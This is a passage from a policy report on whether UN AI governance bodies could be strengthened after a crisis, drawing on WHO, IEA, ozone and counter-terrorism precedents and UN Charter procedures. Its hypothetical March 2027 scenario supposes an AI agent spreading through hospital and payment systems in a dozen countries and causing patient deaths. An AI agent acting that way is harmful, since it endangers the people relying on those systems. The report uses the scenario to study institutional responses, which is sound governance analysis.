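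After a two-week round of talks that month, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators now aim to finish by the World Health Assembly of May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). That would be more than seven years after Tedros declared the emergency, and countries would still have to ratify the agreement.

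### The American withdrawal

President Trump first moved to withdraw the United States from WHO in July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, accusing it of deferring to China. President Biden reversed the decision. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

Lin (2026), in the Chinese-language *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, compiles reports from several news organisations on the consequences of the US withdrawal. WHO cut its basic budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 per cent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34. Of the 9,401 people it employed at the start of 2025, 2,371 had lost their jobs or left within half a year. Tedros called 2025 the hardest year in WHO's history.

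China has not filled the gap left by the United States. It is now the largest payer of compulsory dues, but its voluntary contributions were still low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 China promised another $500 million over five years. Seventeen months later, Lin found no record that it had paid any of the money.

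The United States has also opposed pandemic agreements outside WHO. In autumn 2026 it blocked a UN declaration on pandemic preparedness, according to *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026), an article on the Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site. Erica Schwartz, head of the US disease control agency, objected to "divisive ideologies" and cited the unresolved dispute over sharing pathogens and drug patents.

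### The five questions

| | SARS, 2003 | Ebola, 2014 | COVID-19, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What existed before? | Outdated rules, a revision under way and a working alert network | Modern rules, few emergency staff and no core emergency fund | Modern rules, an emergencies programme and a small fund |
| What changed, and how fast? | Political backing within three months, binding rules in just over two years | A separate UN mission six weeks after the declaration, a new WHO programme within two years | Amended rules in just over four years, a treaty in just over five |
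| Who decided, and who could block? | The World Health Assembly decided; any government could keep WHO's teams out | Ban created the mission; WHO's members refused to raise dues | The World Health Assembly decided; China controlled the evidence and the United States could withdraw its money |
| Would it have happened without WHO? | Probably not | The mission could have, but it relied on WHO's expertise | Governments could have negotiated at the UN, but WHO already had the rules and the experts |
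| Did it last? | The rules did, though many governments broke them in 2014 | The mission closed in 2015; the programme survived | The amendments are in force; the treaty is not |

### Why the results differed

In 2003 WHO staff acted early and helped to contain SARS within months, so governments were approving an approach they had seen work. Gro Harlem Brundtland, then Director-General, had also publicly criticised China for its secrecy, which made it hard to accuse her of protecting a powerful member. In 2014 WHO had more legal authority than in 2003 but used it less well, because its leaders lacked the nerve to declare an emergency and the staff to manage one.

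The 2005 revision went faster than the Pandemic Agreement largely because it could start from existing drafts, using ideas that WHO had been testing since the 1990s. Governments began work on the Pandemic Agreement only in December 2021, almost two years into the pandemic, and had to settle questions about patents and fair access that no earlier draft had resolved. By the time they agreed on a text, many voters and politicians wanted to forget about the pandemic.

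Support from the great powers helped in 2014, but it went to a mission outside WHO. In 2020 the United States and China were accusing each other, and WHO, which needed American money and Chinese information, could hardly satisfy both. An international body dealing with AI would be in much the same position, with the added difficulty that the United States would have both the money and much of the evidence.

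Governments gave WHO new legal authority after SARS and again after COVID-19, but found it much harder to give it a reliable income. Although they agreed in 2022 to raise dues in stages until these covered half of the basic budget, they put a new fund for pandemic preparedness at the World Bank that year, not at WHO. Donors can stop voluntary contributions at any time, so an organisation that depends on them is least secure just after it has angered a donor.

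### How a crisis can discredit a body

COVID-19 strengthened WHO's legal position but weakened its finances, so a crisis can both help and harm a standing body. Part of the damage came from how people assign blame. Critics judged WHO by what it failed to find out in Wuhan, even though it could not enter the city without permission. A body that already exists when a disaster happens is an easy target for blame, especially from governments with failures of their own to explain.

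The harm can also last into the next emergency. Critics accused WHO of overreacting to the 2009 flu, and the memory of this was one reason its leaders hesitated over Ebola. Critics then accused them of responding too slowly. An organisation punished for both false alarms and late ones may learn to wait for more certainty than it can get in time to act.

The simple estimate of a reserve institution's worth, *p* × *u* × *G*, includes only the gain from a successful upgrade and omits the possibility that a shock discredits the body. If *q* is the chance of that happening and *L* is the value of what the body would then lose, the institution is worth *p* × *u* × *G* minus *q* × *L*. *L* was large for WHO because WHO also runs vaccination campaigns and tracks ordinary diseases, and the cuts after the American withdrawal reached well beyond its emergency work.

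The AI panel has less to lose than WHO. It has no field staff, cannot declare an emergency and already works with little UN money, so nobody could reasonably blame it for failing to stop a disaster. But a brief that proved wrong could still damage its reputation, and its members might then hesitate to write another, as WHO's leaders hesitated after 2009.

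## How the two bodies could be given more power

WHO's members could write binding rules after SARS because its constitution allowed them to. The panel and the Dialogue belong to the UN General Assembly, which cannot write binding rules for governments. The Assembly could change either body's terms at any time, but it cannot grant some of the powers that would matter most in a crisis.

### What the UN Charter allows

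The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue by resolution, so it can give them new tasks by another resolution. Article 22 of the UN Charter allows it to set up whatever subsidiary organs it needs. Each of the 193 member states has one vote. Under Article 18, most decisions need more than half of the members present and voting, while budget questions and recommendations on international peace and security need two-thirds. Members that abstain are not counted as voting.

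If the 117 governments that voted for the panel's members supported an upgrade, opponents would need 59 votes to block a two-thirds majority and could not block a simple majority.

The General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations, except when it is running the UN itself or dividing its costs among members, and it cannot give either body a power it lacks. It could authorise the panel to ask an AI developer for records, but the developer or its government could refuse.

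The Security Council can go further, because Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges every member to carry out its decisions. To order sanctions or other measures, the Council must first find that a threat to the peace exists. It needs nine of its fifteen votes, with no permanent member voting against. In 2004 it required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. It could presumably also order governments to hand over evidence about a dangerous AI system, though it has never tried. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, could each veto such an order but could not veto a meeting, because procedural decisions need only nine votes.

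Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council any matter he or she believes may threaten international peace and security. The Council will then consider the matter, but it does not have to act. When Guterres invoked the article over Gaza in December 2023, the Council voted two days later on a draft resolution, which the United States vetoed.

After a veto, governments can turn to an emergency special session of the Assembly. Under a 1950 resolution quoted in UN Web TV's *Emergency Special Sessions*, the Assembly can meet within 24 hours if disagreement among the permanent members has kept the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace. A majority of UN members can request a session, and so can the Council, where the request can't be vetoed. The United Nations' *What is a UN General Assembly emergency special session* gives the example of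 2022, when Russia vetoed a Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine and the Assembly met in such a session and condemned the invasion within a week.

Governments would not need an emergency special session of the UN General Assembly to give the panel or the Dialogue more power. The Assembly's regular session now runs all year, and the Assembly adopted the two bodies' terms in an ordinary plenary meeting, without sending the draft to a committee. An emergency special session would draw more attention, but its resolutions would still be recommendations.

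### Six possible upgrades

The table lists six upgrades, roughly from lightest to heaviest. The entries on decisions and binding force follow from the Charter and the Assembly's practice. The costs and times are conjecture. The cost of the new agency is the Ebola reviewers' estimate for a health agency. The other costs assume that a professional post in New York costs the UN about $250,000 a year.

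| Upgrade | Who decides, and by what majority (rule) | Whom it binds (rule) | Yearly cost (estimate) | Time until it works (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rapid-assessment task for the panel | The panel itself, or the Assembly by simple majority | Only the panel | $1–2 million | Days to 3 months |
| Incident-reporting hub | The Assembly by simple majority; two-thirds for money from the UN budget | Nobody outside the UN | $5–10 million | 6–12 months |
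| Right to request information from developers | The Assembly by simple majority | Nobody, unless a treaty or the Security Council adds a duty to answer | $3–5 million | 3–6 months; years for a treaty |
| Emergency session of the Dialogue | The Assembly by simple majority | Nobody | $1 million a session | 2–6 weeks |
| Mandate to negotiate | The Assembly by simple majority | Only states that join the resulting treaty | $2–5 million | 1–5 months to begin; 5 months to several years to finish |
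| New agency | The Assembly by simple majority for a UN programme; a treaty for an independent agency | States that join, if a treaty creates it | $100 million or more | 1–2 years by resolution; 3 or more by treaty |

The panel has already carried out a rapid assessment without being told to. A standing task to make such assessments would add a deadline and some staff, and would give the panel a clear answer to governments that read the clause on thematic briefs narrowly. The members could adopt much of this as their own procedure now, for example by agreeing to publish a first factual note within two weeks of a serious incident.

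The incident-reporting hub would revive the voluntary sharing that the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed in 2024. It would need people on duty at all hours, secure storage and a definition of an incident. The definition could take longest, because every government would want to know whether it had to report an accident in a military laboratory. The Assembly could not require such reports without lifting the limit to non-military AI in the two bodies' terms.

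A right to request information would fill the gap that the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident exposed, but unless companies had a duty to answer, the panel would have to rely on embarrassing those that refused. It could do this by publishing a list of its requests and the replies. That might persuade a company that sells to the public and wants governments' trust, but probably not one whose lawyers expected the records to be used in court.

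An emergency session of the Dialogue would need a short resolution, because the existing terms provide for only one meeting a year. The President of the General Assembly could avoid the need for a resolution by calling an informal meeting under another name and inviting companies and scientists. The session could spread information and reassure people, but it would produce only another summary unless it had a text to discuss.

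The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments on common understandings, which already gives governments the beginnings of a mandate to negotiate. The General Assembly could turn these consultations into treaty talks by adding a paragraph to a resolution. The Charter also allows the Economic and Social Council, a UN body of 54 states, to prepare draft treaties and call conferences on matters within its field, though neither route would make governments agree faster.

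A new agency could take two forms. The Assembly could create a UN programme by resolution, as it did with the UN Environment Programme in 1972, to collect reports and train officials, but the programme could not inspect anyone without their consent. An agency with inspectors would need a treaty. Under Article 59 of the UN Charter, the UN is to initiate negotiations for new specialised agencies where appropriate, and each government would then decide whether to join. Either kind of agency might replace the panel instead of strengthening it.

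The third premise, that governments could upgrade the two bodies quickly, is therefore true of the lighter options but mostly false of the one that would help most, access to developers' records. The Assembly cannot vote to make developers open their records.

### Staff and money

The Assembly can pass a resolution months before anyone has the means to carry it out. Before it approves new work, the UN Secretariat estimates the cost, and the Assembly's budget committee examines the estimate. The committee customarily tries to reach consensus, which gives the largest contributors more influence than their single votes would give them. The United States is responsible for 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and China for about 20 per cent.

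New posts would also compete with existing ones for funding. The Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (2026) finds that resources and political support for international organisations are declining fast. A government that agreed to 20 jobs at an incident hub would have to explain to other delegations why their programmes were losing staff.

Donors can pay sooner, but donor funding caused the panel's trouble over conflicts of interest. Borrowing staff is probably a better emergency measure. National AI safety institutes could agree now to lend the panel a few named engineers if an incident met certain conditions, and the UN could arrange their security clearances and contracts in advance. The agreement would cost very little until it was used. It would also give the panel people who can read an AI agent's logs, and that skill matters more than the number of staff posts.

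### More power and less independence

Some supporters of the panel would refuse several of these upgrades even if they were free. Its members can speak plainly because they have little authority. Governments accepted having no right to approve the panel's findings partly because those findings oblige nobody to act. If a report could lead to an inspection or a licence refusal, governments would fight over every nomination to the panel and want to see the text before it was published.

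If the panel had access to confidential records, it would have to exclude some members from some evidence. The members are part-time volunteers with other employers, and a few work for large technology companies. No developer would willingly show its records to a competitor's employee, and a government would object to sharing records that revealed how to attack its banks. Excluding members would weaken the panel's claim that all forty support a finding.

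The present arrangement also limits the panel's independence. The panel depends on developers because it can use only what they choose to release, and on donors because it is funded by donations. A few permanent posts paid for from the UN budget and a legal right to see developers' records would reduce both kinds of dependence, though they would increase the influence of governments. People who call the panel independent usually mean independent of governments, but independence from the company responsible may matter just as much after an AI accident.

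The objection applies most strongly to letting the panel recommend, negotiate or compel, and only weakly to giving it staff and a deadline. Separating the gathering of evidence from the judging of it would answer much of the objection. A small office in the Secretariat could receive incident reports, ask for records, remove secret material, and give all forty members the same file. The members would judge the evidence but have no say over whom to investigate. The IAEA divided the work in a similar way in 1986, when its secretariat dealt with Moscow and INSAG assessed the Chernobyl accident. The most useful way to strengthen the panel might therefore be to add this office, which would effectively be a new institution, and leave the panel itself almost unchanged.

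### The Emergency Platform

Governments could save time in a crisis by agreeing on a *trigger* beforehand. This is a rule that activates a body's extra powers when a defined event occurs, without a new decision. The UN recently tried and failed to create a trigger for crises in general.

In September 2021 Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform in *Our Common Agenda*, his plan for reforming the UN. *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman, 2024) says the Platform would start automatically in any sufficiently large crisis, whatever the cause. The Platform would bring together national leaders, UN agencies, international lenders, companies and experts. It would have no permanent staff or members and would close when the crisis was over.

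Guterres set out the details in *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (United Nations, March 2023). He asked the Assembly for standing authority to convene the Platform "automatically" after a shock of sufficient scale, severity and reach. In practice he would decide when a shock qualified, after consulting the Assembly's President, the governments concerned and the relevant agencies. He would consider how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was, and whether existing bodies could cope. He set no numerical threshold. UN agencies would lend staff from a list drawn up in advance, and existing funds would cover the first costs. He named large-scale disruption in cyberspace as one possible shock but did not mention AI.

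The once automatic trigger thus depended on one official's judgement, which probably made it easier to use but harder for governments to accept. A week after the details came out, the Group of 77 and China declined to discuss them, citing the short notice and the details' "great complexity and implications" for the UN's work (Group of 77, 2023).

Hoffman describes how negotiators then weakened the proposal in successive drafts of the Pact for the Future. In January 2024 they encouraged the Secretary-General to convene a Platform after a shock that affected several regions. In May they changed the name to "emergency platforms", in the plural and without capitals, so that nobody would mistake them for a permanent institution. The July draft added national consent and a promise not to interfere with the Security Council. By late August, the Secretary-General would only present procedures for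 governments to consider.

Hoffman, writing in September, still expected governments to agree on some mechanism. Negotiators removed the platforms in the fourth revision of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), dated 13 September. *Emergency powers for the UN Secretary-General are quietly dropped* (Häring, 2024), by a German blogger who opposed the plan, sets the two versions side by side. The final text the United Nations circulated to governments asks the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" to such shocks within his existing authority. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 22 September, after voting 143 to 7 to set aside a last-minute Russian amendment (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 22–23 September 2024*, 2024).

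Little had followed by the middle of 2025. According to the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, officials had by then formed an internal team and written a short paper, and they planned to consult governments at the end of the year.

### Why governments refused a trigger

The negotiations were private, and the published drafts do not show who had the passage removed. Häring reports that Republican members of the US Congress attacked the plan as a threat to American sovereignty a few days before its removal became public, but by then negotiators had rewritten the text. Hoffman found the strongest critics among the Group of 77 and China, and the most vocal supporters in western and northern Europe.

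The critics' reasons, as Hoffman lists them, partly contradict one another. Some governments feared that the Secretary-General would use the Platform to interfere in their affairs. Others expected him to use it too rarely, because a crisis might count as global only once it hurt rich countries. Several thought it duplicated the work of existing agencies. Critics also argued that he needed no new authority because he could already call people together and go to the Council under Article 99, and that a formal procedure might only slow him down.

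Good evidence supports the last argument. In April 2022, without a trigger, Guterres convened a crisis group on food, energy and finance, recruited six heads of state and government to champion it, and won the Assembly's approval a month later. Governments had little reason to give up a decision in advance if the Platform would only do the same, and they had reason to worry if it would do more. A trigger would commit them to act in a situation they could not yet foresee, without the chance to vote against a resolution they disliked.

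Governments promised the panel and the Dialogue in the same agreement from which they removed the platforms. They accepted new bodies for AI but would not let anyone expand a UN response without asking them first, so they are unlikely to accept a general AI trigger, though they might accept a narrower one. In 2005, governments let WHO's Director-General declare health emergencies because the subject was narrow, the criteria were written down and the resulting advice was not binding. An AI version might require the panel's co-chairs to brief the Assembly within fourteen days if, say, twenty governments reported harm from the same system. This would speed up the sharing of facts and leave every decision with governments.

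### A severe incident in March 2027

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 an AI agent developed by an American company spreads through hospital and payment systems in a dozen countries, and patients die. The company admits within a day the agent is its own, and nobody suspects that a military was involved. For each date below, the rules come first, then the conjecture.

**After 3 days (4 March).** The Secretary-General can go to the Security Council under Article 99, any Council member can ask for a meeting, and the panel can start a thematic brief without permission. Only the company, or a government with authority over it, can give the panel access to the company's records. A new Secretary-General would be only two months into the job and would face competing demands. *Key Messages to the next SG* (2026), for instance, asks the new Secretary-General to put peacekeeping first. The Council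 would probably meet, someone would issue a public statement, and the panel's members would make some hurried calls. The AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing would probably matter more than all of these. The panel and the Dialogue would have no new powers.

**After 30 days (31 March).** The Assembly can adopt a resolution at any time by the majorities described above. In 2014 it endorsed the UN's Ebola mission two days after receiving the plan, but the large powers agreed and the text was simple. The resolution setting the terms of the panel and the Dialogue took much longer. Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2025) reported in late March 2025 that a first draft had circulated the week before, and the Assembly adopted the resolution in late August. At that pace, a text begun on the day of the incident would pass in August 2027.

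The most likely result by the end of March is a one-page resolution that expresses sympathy for the victims, asks the panel for a rapid assessment and invites companies and governments to share what they know. By then, a few donors would probably have promised money, and one or two institutes might have lent staff. Even this would depend on the United States not campaigning against it.

**After 90 days (30 May).** The second Dialogue is due to open in New York on 3 May, 63 days after the incident. If the panel took 62 days, as it did for its brief on OpenAI's agents, its assessment would appear on 2 or 3 May, just in time for the opening.

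This coincidence is the best argument for the two bodies in the example. Ministers who might have skipped the Dialogue would come, and they would arrive with a common account of the incident. They could plausibly agree on what counts as a serious AI incident and how soon a government should warn others. They would still not agree to a duty to give the panel evidence, and the hub would still be only a proposal with a cost estimate. An incident in June would not coincide with the Dialogue.

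**By day 300 (26 December)**, the Assembly will have begun its 82nd session, which is to review the Global Digital Compact. The session opens in September, about 200 days after the incident, but runs until September 2028, so the review could still be months away. The Assembly would also be due to vote on the next year's budget around day 300.

By then the panel would probably have a formal rapid-assessment task and a few staff posts, and governments might have approved a voluntary reporting hub. The hub would hardly be working yet. Even the panel first met in person only in April 2026, eight months after the Assembly created it, according to the United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Treaty talks might have started, but a finished treaty is unlikely because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's 1985 guidelines, and a new agency is even less likely. If the United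 States had opposed the whole effort, the Assembly could still have passed the same resolutions, but the hub would be short of money and American reports.

The review makes this easier because governments will have to discuss the two bodies anyway, but it also gives opponents a chance to shut them down or cut them back. A panel that had just offended a powerful government would be an obvious target. The next scheduled opportunity is the review of the whole Pact for the Future, which heads of government plan to hold when the 83rd session opens in September 2028. Supporters who want an upgrade to be possible at short notice therefore have until about the middle of 2027 to draft the resolution, estimate its cost and find governments from several regions to sponsor it, whether or not anything has gone wrong by then.

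## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A resolution drafted by the middle of 2027 would help only if governments then wanted to pass it. Chernobyl, the financial crisis and the three epidemics give some idea of when governments strengthen a body they already have. But they did so at least in part in most of those cases, so it is hard to tell what was different when they bypassed it. After the oil embargo of 1973 and the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments created new bodies. In the ozone negotiations of 1985 to 1987, they added binding limits to a treaty that had none, and people still disagree about how much a shock contributed.

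### The oil embargo and the International Energy Agency

In October 1973 Arab oil producers began cutting their output from about 20.8 to 15.8 million barrels a day. They also stopped deliveries to the United States, the Netherlands and several other countries, to make them change their policies towards Israel. Within months the benchmark price of a barrel rose from $2.59 to $11.65.

The OECD had an Oil Committee and a plan for such an emergency. Under the plan, the OECD's European members would divide most of the available oil in proportion to their normal consumption, and the committee would decide who needed the rest. But the plan needed the unanimous agreement of the OECD's Council to start, and nobody formally proposed using it. The committee met four times during the crisis but mostly left governments and oil companies to manage on their own, according to Richard Scott, who worked on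 the founding of the International Energy Agency (IEA) and became its chief lawyer. Ulf Lantzke, the IEA's first director, thought the decisive obstacle had been a lack of information.

In December 1973 the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, proposed a new group of oil-consuming countries. Negotiators spent most of the next year writing its treaty, and sixteen governments founded the IEA in November 1974. They placed it within the OECD but gave it its own board, budget and voting rules, with votes weighted partly by oil consumption. Scott explains that the OECD offered staff, offices, legal status and statistical expertise, but that its unanimity rule would have let countries outside the new agency obstruct it. France, which did not join, could have blocked the arrangement but abstained.

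The founders thus bypassed the Oil Committee but still used the OECD. This counts against the idea of latent crisis infrastructure, because most of what they reused belonged to the OECD and would have existed without the committee. Governments could likewise attach a new AI agency to the UN whether or not the panel existed.

The founders also accepted a trigger of the kind that UN members rejected in 2024. If the IEA's staff found that oil supplies had fallen below a level fixed in the treaty, they could start the sharing system without a prior vote by governments. But an oil shortage is much easier to measure than an AI incident, and the sixteen governments had more similar interests than the UN's members do. They had also just watched a plan fail because it needed unanimity.

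Better institutions might not have spared the industrial countries much trouble. The second volume of the IEA's *History of the International Energy Agency* suggests that those countries were vulnerable more because they had been optimistic and passive about oil for years than because their institutions were weak.

### The attacks of 11 September and the Counter-Terrorism Committee

Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1373. It obliged every UN member to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. The Council also created a committee of its fifteen members to monitor compliance (UN Counter-Terrorism Committee, *Counter-Terrorism Committee marks anniversary on 28 September*, 2022).

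A General Assembly committee had been drafting terrorism treaties since 1996, but the Council did not wait for it. Twelve international agreements on terrorism already existed and few states had joined them, according to a summary published with the UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1373 (2001)* (2001). The Council took several of the new duties from one of these, a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that was not yet in force. In a single vote, it bound all governments to rules that most had so far ignored. But the Council's new committee did not get an executive directorate to support its work until 2004, according to the UN.

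The Security Council bypassed the General Assembly's terrorism committee, but the Council was itself an existing institution taking on more work. The panel and the Dialogue also belong to the Assembly, so the Council could bypass them too. If an AI-assisted attack killed thousands of people and the permanent members agreed on a response, the Council would have little reason to hand the work to the panel or the Dialogue.

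### The ozone treaty and the hole over Antarctica

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Three years later the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) brought together experts from 32 countries to plan research and monitoring, according to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*. In March 1985 governments adopted a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate on research but accepted no limits on CFCs. They also asked UNEP to hold talks on limits, aiming for a binding agreement in 1987.

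In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to the Vienna Convention, setting binding limits on eight chemicals.

Accounts differ on how much the discovery of the ozone hole mattered. Earth Magazine finds that efforts to regulate CFCs had made little progress before it. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* cites a 2015 Deloitte estimate that the protocol would have come five to ten years later without the discovery. Benedick (2005), who had led the American negotiators, told the US Senate that the protocol was preventive. In his account, governments accepted real costs because of scientific theories, not in reaction to harmful events. RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, takes a middle view, arguing that NASA, a group at the South Pole or Japanese researchers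 would soon have found the hole, with similar effects on the negotiations.

Both extremes come from sources with a stake in the answer. UKRI funds the British Antarctic Survey, whose scientists made the discovery, and Benedick had reason to credit the foresight of diplomats. Deloitte's figure is hard to accept if other teams were so close. Governments had also set the 1987 target before they heard of the hole, and when they adopted the protocol nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. The discovery probably made them more willing to accept deep cuts. Later evidence of damage clearly did, since by Benedick's account they extended the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90.

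The ozone case therefore supports maintaining a weak institution, but not relying on a disaster to strengthen it. The Vienna Convention set a date for the next negotiation, and alarming news arrived while governments were preparing for it.

### The cases side by side

The table orders the cases by the time between the shock and the main decision. The count starts when WHO declared an emergency for Ebola and COVID-19, when doctors or scientists identified SARS and the ozone problem, and when OpenAI disclosed its part in the 2026 incident.

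| Shock | What existed | What changed, and how fast | Who decided, and who could block | Without the existing body? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September attacks, 2001 | An Assembly committee on terrorism treaties | New Security Council committee and binding duties: 17 days | The Council; any permanent member could block | Yes | Yes |
| Ebola, 2014 | WHO | Separate UN mission: 42 days | The Secretary-General, with the Assembly's support | Probably, with difficulty | Closed in 2015 |
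| OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, 2026 | The panel and the Dialogue | US-China incident channel: 66 days | Two governments; either could block | Yes | Too early to tell |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA | Two treaties: 5 months | Its members, by consensus | Probably not so soon | Yes |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Financial Stability Forum | Financial Stability Board: 6½ months | G20 leaders; any large economy could block | Probably something similar | Yes |
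| Oil embargo, 1973 | OECD Oil Committee | IEA: 13 months | Sixteen governments; any OECD member could keep it out of the OECD | Yes | Yes |
| SARS, 2003 | WHO | Binding rules: 27 months | WHO's members | Probably not | Yes, despite breaches |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Vienna Convention and UNEP | Binding limits: 28 months | Governments; the main CFC producers could block | Probably later | Yes, and grew stricter |
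| COVID-19, 2020 | WHO | Amended rules: 52 months; treaty: 64 months | WHO's members; China controlled the evidence | Possibly, through the UN | Rules in force, treaty not |

The three fastest decisions were all bypasses. They were fast because few parties had to agree, or because the Assembly only had to endorse a plan somebody else had written. This undermines one of the main arguments for standing bodies, that setting up a new one takes too long.

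The argument holds better for what comes after the decision. The UN's Ebola mission lost two critical months getting started, and the Counter-Terrorism Committee waited years for its directorate. An existing body also seems to save time when governments want a treaty. The IAEA's members had two treaties within five months. The IEA's founders needed thirteen months for one, although it was far more demanding.

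### Four conditions for an upgrade

When governments strengthened an existing body, they usually had most of the following:

- the support of the states whose cooperation the body needed most;
- a draft text to work from;
- a body they trusted on the facts;
- a problem that its mandate already covered.

The support of the most important states comes closest to being necessary. After Three Mile Island, the IAEA had the mandate and a director general who wanted new conventions, but its Board refused him. The General Assembly's commission on the financial crisis had a Nobel laureate and an ambitious programme, but the United States opposed it. COVID-19 is only a partial exception. The United States proposed changes to WHO's rules in 2022 and joined the consensus on the 2024 amendments, though it later rejected them. WHO's members adopted the pandemic treaty without American support, but the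 treaty is not yet in force and WHO has lost its largest funder. France's absence did the IEA less harm, because the countries that joined consumed enough oil to make sharing it worthwhile. A majority can give a body legal authority, but the body can do little with it if the states that hold the money or the evidence don't take part.

Having a draft text ready affects how quickly governments decide more than what they decide. Without one, WHO's members took more than five years to agree on a pandemic treaty, but they did agree. Governments needed hardly any text to endorse the Ebola mission. A draft can also help bodies other than the one that wrote it. In 2001 the Security Council adopted rules that governments had negotiated in the General Assembly and had its own committee monitor them. The G7 may one day adopt a scheme for reporting AI incidents that the panel's supporters drafted.

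Trust on the facts best separates the institutions that were upgraded from those that were bypassed. WHO had earned that trust during SARS but had lost much of it by September 2014. The OECD lacked the information its members needed in 1973. The Financial Stability Forum fits this pattern less well. Its members had missed the danger in early 2007, but governments apparently forgave the mistake once the Forum had produced a useful plan.

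An institution's mandate rarely determines whether governments use it in a crisis. WHO's mandate covered Ebola and the OECD's covered oil, but governments still bypassed WHO and the OECD's Oil Committee. The Economic Community of West African States moved from trade into peacekeeping when its members wanted it to. Members who oppose a new role can point to a narrow mandate, but a determined majority can usually widen it.

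### Allowing for forgotten failures

All these conditions come from a biased sample, because people write histories of institutions that grew after a crisis and seldom of those that carried on as before. Chernobyl is exceptional even within the IAEA's history. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the agency's members settled for an action plan that relied on voluntary measures.

Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, avoided much of this bias by examining how 75 major international organisations responded to the same shock, the pandemic, between March and June 2020. Although it was one of the largest shocks in decades, about one in four organisations (18) took on new tasks or started new policy instruments. Another 35 used the tools they already had, and 22 did little or nothing.

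That rate is probably too high for the panel and the Dialogue. The study drew its sample from a list of the most politically relevant organisations and counted changes much smaller than an upgrade, such as a new short-term credit line at the IMF. But it ended in June 2020, so it missed later changes, including the new pandemic rules. The one-fifth figure used earlier to illustrate *u*, the chance that governments upgrade the two bodies after a shock, now looks optimistic.

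Staffing made one of the clearest differences. Organisations with larger secretariats were significantly more likely to expand, while budget size and the leader's political experience had no significant effect in the main analysis. Debre and Dijkstra reason that a large secretariat can move people to crisis work and draft proposals while member governments are not meeting. The Financial Stability Forum managed with fewer than ten staff because central banks and regulators did much of its work. The panel's members are part-time volunteers without similar support.

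The study also bears on two of the four conditions. Organisations in hard-hit fields such as health and trade were no more likely to expand than others, which fits the modest role of mandates. Organisations that had both the United States and China as members did not do significantly worse than others. That seems to contradict the importance of great-power support, but Debre and Dijkstra call their measure crude. They add that many governing bodies were not meeting continuously, so neither country may have had the chance to object. Secretariats could start much of this work on their own. The panel can likewise start a thematic brief on its own, but it cannot give itself access to a developer's records.

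### How the panel and the Dialogue score

| Condition | Panel | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the states that matter most | Not met: the United States voted against its members | Not met: the United States attends but rejects global governance |
| Draft text | Not met: the panel may not prescribe | Partly met: consultations are due in 2027, but there is no text |
| Trusted on the facts | Partly met: a useful first brief, but disputed framing and funding | Not met: it has no means of establishing facts |
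| Problem within the mandate | Partly met: civilian AI only | Partly met: civilian AI only, and no incident sharing |

American opposition affects these scores most. China speaks more warmly of the UN, but it has founded its own AI organisation and has not had to say whether it would open its laboratories to anyone.

The missing text is the easiest gap to fill. At the Barbados summit in November, Guterres suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The Express Tribune, 2026). These are only headings, but diplomats could turn them into a draft before the second Dialogue. The panel cannot propose a draft, although its members could describe what has worked in aviation or medicine.

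The panel's score for trust could rise or fall. Tucker and colleagues disputed the panel's choice of case and its explanation, but they objected mostly to emphasis and blame and did not dispute the basic sequence of events. The donor ties that Ahmed reported are potentially more damaging, because a government that disliked a future brief could cite them without addressing the brief's findings.

Neither UN body fully meets any of the four conditions, whereas the Financial Stability Forum met all of them reasonably well by the autumn of 2008. The UN bodies are closer to the OECD's Oil Committee in 1973, which had a mandate and a partial plan but lacked information and agreement among its members.

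### Why AI is a harder case

According to UN News (2026), the panel's Preliminary Report drew attention to how few governments and companies control powerful AI systems. Sixteen oil-consuming countries could protect themselves without France, but an AI body without the United States would have no power over most of the leading developers.

Concentration can also make agreement easier, because there are fewer parties to persuade. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, backed international limits in 1986. AI executives took a step in that direction in September 2026, when the heads of major companies pleaded with the UN to set controls on their technology, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Six days later, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord with President Trump, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for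 independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation. DuPont could also hope to sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas a company that gives up its most advanced model has no obvious replacement to sell.

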